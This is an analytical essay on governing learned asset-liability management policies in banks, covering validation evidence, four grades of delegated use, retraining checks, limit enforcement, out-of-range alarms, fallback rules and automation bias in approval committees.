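- **The portfolio is visible even when the reasoning is not.** A bank can calculate its sensitivity gaps after each proposed trade and reject the trade if they are too large. A scoring model for loans offers no such check, because the bank learns only years later whether the borrower repaid.
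- **Treasuries already rely on judgement that nobody can write down.** Banks accept that judgement because of a treasurer's record, and they set limits on it.
- **A known mechanism does not guarantee good behaviour.** Zernikov's formulas for hedging options were short enough to read and still failed in 2022.
- **Better decisions can look wrong.** Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by the Dutch central bank and markets authority, which observes that AI can produce unintuitive estimates of credit exposure that turn out to be more accurate than traditional ones. A rule that every decision must seem intuitive would reject some improvements. The Swiss commentary on cdbf.ch makes the broader point that strict explanation rules would in effect ban the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better tools for managing risk.

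The comparison with a treasurer has limits. A treasurer can answer questions before acting, notice that depositors are queuing outside, and lose their job over a bad decision. People do invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but a bank has many years of experience with how treasurers fail and very little with how learned policies do. Checking each month's portfolio is also not enough in ALM, because a trade that passes the check today may help to create a position that the bank cannot sell next year. The treasury therefore also needs to check what position a series of acceptable trades is building.

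Testing can therefore replace understanding the mechanism only in conditions that the tests cover or that are similar enough to those tested. Test results alone can't establish what counts as similar enough. To judge whether a deposit run resembles the test scenarios, someone has to know what inputs the network takes, what it was rewarded for and what its simulated customers could do.

But that kind of understanding is available. Anyone with access to the training code can see how simulated deposits behave, when the scoring stops and what each bond costs, even though nobody can make sense of all the weights. These facts explain much of the policy's behaviour. They also let a reviewer predict failures that no one has tested for, which, according to the argument, requires understanding the mechanism. A bank that buys a network from a vendor and cannot inspect the simulation is in a much weaker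 position. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, treats a third-party model that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

So the argument supports a narrower restriction than a general ban. A bank should not use a policy to make decisions in conditions where it has neither tested the policy's behaviour nor found a reason in the design to expect that behaviour to continue. How the bank then restricts the policy's use is a separate decision.

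In 2020, Krabichler and Teichmann called it a common misunderstanding that regulators would never approve Deep ALM. They predicted that regulators "will never object" if they get convincing arguments that the method is accurate and resilient, for example from a strong framework for validation and model risk management.

The texts since then partly support Krabichler and Teichmann. None of the US, UK, Swiss or EU documents bans neural networks from ALM, and the US agencies now explicitly accept benchmarking where theory is impractical. But a US bank also faces no criticism merely for ignoring the guidance, so the absence of an objection would reveal little about the quality of its evidence. The prediction is also hard to test because, if a regulator did object, Krabichler and Teichmann could reply that the arguments had not been convincing. They cite no case of a regulator approving such a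 policy.

Their condition is harder to meet than they imply. In the same paragraph, they call the intensive validation of traditional models obsolete and then rely on strong validation to persuade the regulators. They acknowledge elsewhere that the technique was not yet mature and that controlling its model risk would be a key challenge. Their evidence at the time was one simulated comparison with a weak benchmark, so a supervisor could have objected to deploying that prototype without proving them wrong.

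## From test results to permitted use

A bank can start using a learned policy before anyone has proved that it is the best one. It needs enough evidence that the likely gain outweighs the cost of a fault that the tests missed, and it can lower that cost by restricting the policy. If the policy gains $g$ when it works and loses $h$ when such a fault appears, using it pays on average if the probability $p$ of the fault satisfies

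$$p<\frac{g}{g+h}$$

In simulation, the Swiss network's five-year lead over its best benchmark was about 2% of starting equity. If an unrestricted policy could lose all the equity, $p$ would have to be below 2/102, or about 2%. If limits kept the policy close to a simple rule, so that it earned only half the lead but could lose at most 4% of equity, $p$ could be as high as 20%. The treasurer who doubted the scenario generator in an earlier example put the chance of a liquidity breach at up to 2.2%. If every breach led to failure, that would be slightly too high for unrestricted use but easily low enough for limited use. A real bank should want a wider margin, because its failure would also hurt depositors and other banks.

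### Four grades of use

Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish how much they delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene. For a learned ALM policy, the answers suggest four grades of permitted use. Each grade requires its own evidence and the evidence for every grade above it in the table.

| Grade | Who decides on trades | Additional evidence needed | Most harmful error |
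|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | The treasury, using its existing method | The simulation's bookkeeping is correct, and staff know which risks it leaves out | A flattering assumption about deposits makes today's balance sheet look safe |
| Recommendations | The asset-liability committee | The policy beats a simple rule that reacts to interest rates, a longer horizon leaves its early decisions unchanged, and people can predict its responses | The committee accepts a trade that makes sense only because the simulation is about to end |
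| Execution within limits | The program, with people handling exceptions | Repeated training runs produce similar exposures, the results survive changed assumptions, and the fallback works | Many small, permitted trades build a position that the bank cannot sell |
| Full execution | The program, within regulatory limits only | Good results in live use through rising, falling and inverted yield curves and a period of deposit withdrawals | The policy keeps trading in a crisis unlike its training, and nobody is ready to take over |

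Englisch and colleagues expect the network to be used first at the second grade, as a "recommender system". They do not intend it to make the committee redundant. Their published results support analysis but not yet recommendations, because they still lack a comparison with a reactive rule and a test of longer horizons. No published study comes close to supporting full execution. Live results will not supply the missing evidence soon, since confirming the network's ordinary advantage would take decades.

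### What institutions have put into use

As of December 2026, no bank, insurer or pension fund is publicly known to use a learned policy to manage its assets and liabilities. Some may do so privately, since institutions have little reason to publish a strategy that works.

The closest examples are research and software. Staff of the Italian insurer Intesa Sanpaolo Vita co-wrote *Continuous-Action Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Allocation of a Life Insurance Company* (Abrate, Angius and colleagues, 2024). The Society of Actuaries published similar research for insurers and pension funds in 2022, with sample code for teaching. Ortec Finance's *Scenario-based machine learning case study* announces a commercial module that proposes portfolios to insurers and asset managers, weighing risk, return and liquidity. The module helps people choose a long-term allocation, so it is nearer to the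 second grade than the third.

Most treasuries are at an earlier stage. The *BCG Treasury Benchmarking Survey* (Vogt, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 banks in Europe and North America. About half of their treasury departments used generative AI in some form, but mainly for slight gains in efficiency, and staff still did much of the balance sheet optimisation by hand. General adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of how banks use AI in ALM. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, also advise caution about banks' claims of "AI adoption", because the term has no clear definition.

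Option hedging provides an example of graded use. According to *Quant of the year*, a profile in the trade publication Risk.net for its 2022 awards, JP Morgan had hedged some index options since 2018 with a data-driven program based on statistical regression. By the time of the profile, machines quoted and hedged 70% of the bank's trading in one class of Euro Stoxx options, and traders only glanced at the orders before execution. In October 2021 the bank began testing a neural network on more complex options, but let it trade only with an internal desk, which then hedged in the market. The simpler method had more freedom than the network, whose performance on new data was still untested. RBC Capital Markets chose the lowest grade of use. *RBC applies 'deep hedging' to stress scenarios* describes a test in which the bank used deep hedging to estimate its trading losses in a market shock.

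An ALM policy should earn each grade more slowly than these programs did, because a bank cannot quickly reverse its mistakes.

### Every retraining produces a new policy

Englisch and colleagues consider retraining the network less of a problem for a bank than for an options desk, since a bank has only one balance sheet to manage. But that balance sheet changes every month, and after each retraining the bank has a different policy from the one it approved.

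The original tests are also less informative if the bank retrains often. A bank that retrains monthly uses only the first decision of each network, but on the 1,600 test paths it follows one network for five years. To test a retraining schedule, the researchers would have to retrain inside the simulation. With monthly retraining, a single five-year path would need 60 training runs of eight to twelve hours each, or 20 to 30 days on the weak processor used in the study. With annual retraining, a path needs five runs, so 20 paths would take 800 to 1,200 hours, which several machines could share. Such a test would show whether every new network repeats the heavy borrowing of the first month.

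A treasury could therefore retrain once a year, and earlier only if its balance sheet or its view of interest rates changes materially. A more general policy would need retraining less often. *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0* reports work on a network that can hedge any book of options instead of one book at a time, but nobody has published an equivalent for a whole bank.

Each time it retrains, the treasury can go through the same routine:

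1. **Repeat the fixed tests.** Run the old and new policies from the new balance sheet on a stored set of yield curves, including the Basel shocks. Add a fresh set each time, because developers who see the same test results every year will gradually tune the network to them.
2. **Train from several random starts.** Use at least five, and decide beforehand which network to keep. The one with the median score is a safer choice than the best, which may owe its place to luck.
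3. **Compare decisions on the same states.** Give both policies several hundred balance sheets and yield curves, and convert their trades into sensitivity gaps.
4. **Find the cause of any large difference.** Train once with the new balance sheet and the old scenarios, then change the scenarios. This shows which of the two altered the strategy.
5. **Escalate.** Send large differences to the validator or the committee, and keep the new policy out of use until they approve it.

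For the comparison of decisions, let $g_\tau(x_k)$ be the gap at maturity $\tau$ that a policy's trades create in state $x_k$, as a percentage of equity. The average difference over $m$ states is

$$D=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_\tau\left|g_\tau^{\text{new}}(x_k)-g_\tau^{\text{old}}(x_k)\right|$$

The treasury should also calculate $D$ between the new networks to see how much difference random starts make on their own. Five new networks are too few for a strict statistical test, because even if nothing relevant had changed, the old network would be the most unusual of the six one time in six. The threshold for escalation should therefore depend mainly on the money at stake. A bank might let the treasury approve a monthly difference below 0.5% of equity, send anything larger to the validator, and involve the committee above 2% or whenever the new policy reverses the direction of a major hedge.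 These figures are illustrative, and each bank must set its own in advance. If the new networks differ from each other by 2%, training is too unstable for automatic execution, however close the chosen network is to the old one.

### Safeguards outside the network

Before a policy influences any decisions, the treasury can run it alongside current practice without trading on it. Each month, staff should record the policy's decision before making their own. This shadow run needs two versions. One starts each month from the bank's actual balance sheet and shows what advice the committee would have received. The other carries the policy's own trades forward on a simulated balance sheet, which reveals positions that build up slowly.

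A shadow run is good at finding practical faults, such as late data or orders too large for the market. A fault that occurs in 10% of months has a 72% chance of appearing within a year and a 92% chance within two. But the run may miss a fault that appears only when the yield curve inverts, so it cannot replace scenario tests.

Once the policy may trade, a separate program should enforce the limits, because the Swiss loss function only penalises breaches and does not prevent them. Let $b$ be the trades of a simple rule and $n$ those of the network. The program executes

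$$a=b+k\,(n-b),\qquad 0\le k\le1$$

with the largest $k$ that keeps the bank within its limits. When $k=1$ the bank follows the network, and when $k=0$ it follows the rule. To cap the extra loss at 4% of equity, as in the opening example, the program could compare the bank's sensitivity gaps with those that the rule alone would have produced. If the absolute differences add up to at most 2% of equity, a movement of up to two points in any or all rates costs about 4% more than under the rule. The treasury should then repeat its tests with the limits switched on, since they can lead to balance sheets that the network never met in training.

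It should also set each limit at a position it would be content to hold for years, because the Swiss policy with swaps went straight to every cap and stayed there.

The next safeguard is an alarm for inputs outside the training range. Checking each input separately is not enough. Suppose the nine-year and ten-year rates have a correlation of 0.99 in training, and let $z_9$ and $z_{10}$ be their distances from average, in standard deviations. A measure of how unusual the pair is, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

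$$d^2=\frac{z_9^2-2\rho z_9z_{10}+z_{10}^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If both rates are one standard deviation above average, $d^2$ is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, $d^2$ is 200, although each rate looks ordinary by itself. With normally distributed inputs, $d^2$ would exceed 13.8 in only one state in a thousand. The monitor should use the full yield curve, because such a kink may not show up in the three numbers the network receives.

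This safeguard fails for deposits because they follow the same path in every Swiss training scenario. The training range for any month is therefore a single number, and the first real figure would fall outside it. The bank has to train on varied deposits before the alarm is useful. This matters more now because, as Vogt and colleagues report, deposit flows are becoming more volatile even among customers who used to be stable. Many banks would be setting up such monitoring for the first time. A benchmarking study that Risk.net lists under *Asset and liability management (ALM)* found that most relied on hard limits for interest rate risk, and only a minority added early-warning indicators.

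When an alarm sounds, the bank needs a fallback rule that can start from whatever balance sheet the network has left. A reactive rule, such as ten-year borrowing triggered by the bank's interest rate sensitivity, would do this better than the fixed schedule if it also renews maturing debts. The treasury can test the handover by switching to the rule in different months of the simulated paths, then counting breaches and measuring how long the exposure takes to return to normal. *Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough* gives a reason to keep such a rule ready. It reports a study of option hedging in which the learned method did 30% worse than conventional hedging in the most realistic simulations. Zernikov's frozen hedges kept some of their benefits in later years but lost others, so a network that still does well on one measure may need replacing.

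### Whether a monthly committee can catch a bad recommendation

Under the second grade, a committee approves every trade, but it can still miss a gradual error. It would probably notice an order to borrow CHF 1 billion in one month. But if the policy adds 0.3 percentage points to the bank's interest rate sensitivity each month, starting from 1%, every proposal looks harmless, and the bank reaches the Swiss limit of 8.5% after 25 months. The committee therefore needs to see where the balance sheet will be in a year if it keeps accepting the advice.

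Experiments on automated advice give further reason for doubt. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without the aid. Users also followed wrong advice that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. The participants were students working under time pressure, and a committee has longer to think. But Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found that this bias also affects experts and teams and is not prevented by training.

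Missed warnings are a particular danger in ALM. If depositors start to leave and the policy has no input that shows this, it proposes an ordinary month's trades, and the committee sees no reason to reject them.

The committee's task is even harder when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of monthly recommendations are seriously wrong, and the committee rejects 60% of those and 10% of the good ones. In about four years, it would see one bad recommendation and reject about five good ones. Roughly nine in ten of its objections would be mistaken, and members could easily learn to stop objecting.

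They could also abandon a good policy too soon. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in a computer forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. If the Swiss network's five-year lead of 2% has a standard deviation of 2.2% and builds up evenly, the network would still trail its benchmark in about one year out of three, so one bad year is weak evidence against it.

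Better explanations may not prevent overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI system's advice with designs that made people think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the advice. These designs reduced overreliance more, but people liked them less. An asset-liability committee can do the same by writing down the exposure it wants before it opens the network's proposal, then discussing only the difference. This takes staff time, and a third of the 46 banks in the Risk.net study run ALM with five or fewer people.

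A bank can also test how well its committee catches faulty recommendations. The validator occasionally substitutes a faulty recommendation for a genuine one and blocks it before execution if the committee approves it. Catching nine out of ten would show, at 95% confidence, only that the true detection rate is above about 61%, and running ten such tests at monthly meetings would take most of a year. Until a committee has such a test record, the bank should not treat its approval as a safeguard equal to a hard limit. A committee that meets monthly also cannot stop a bank run, so someone must have the authority to switch to the fallback rule on any day.
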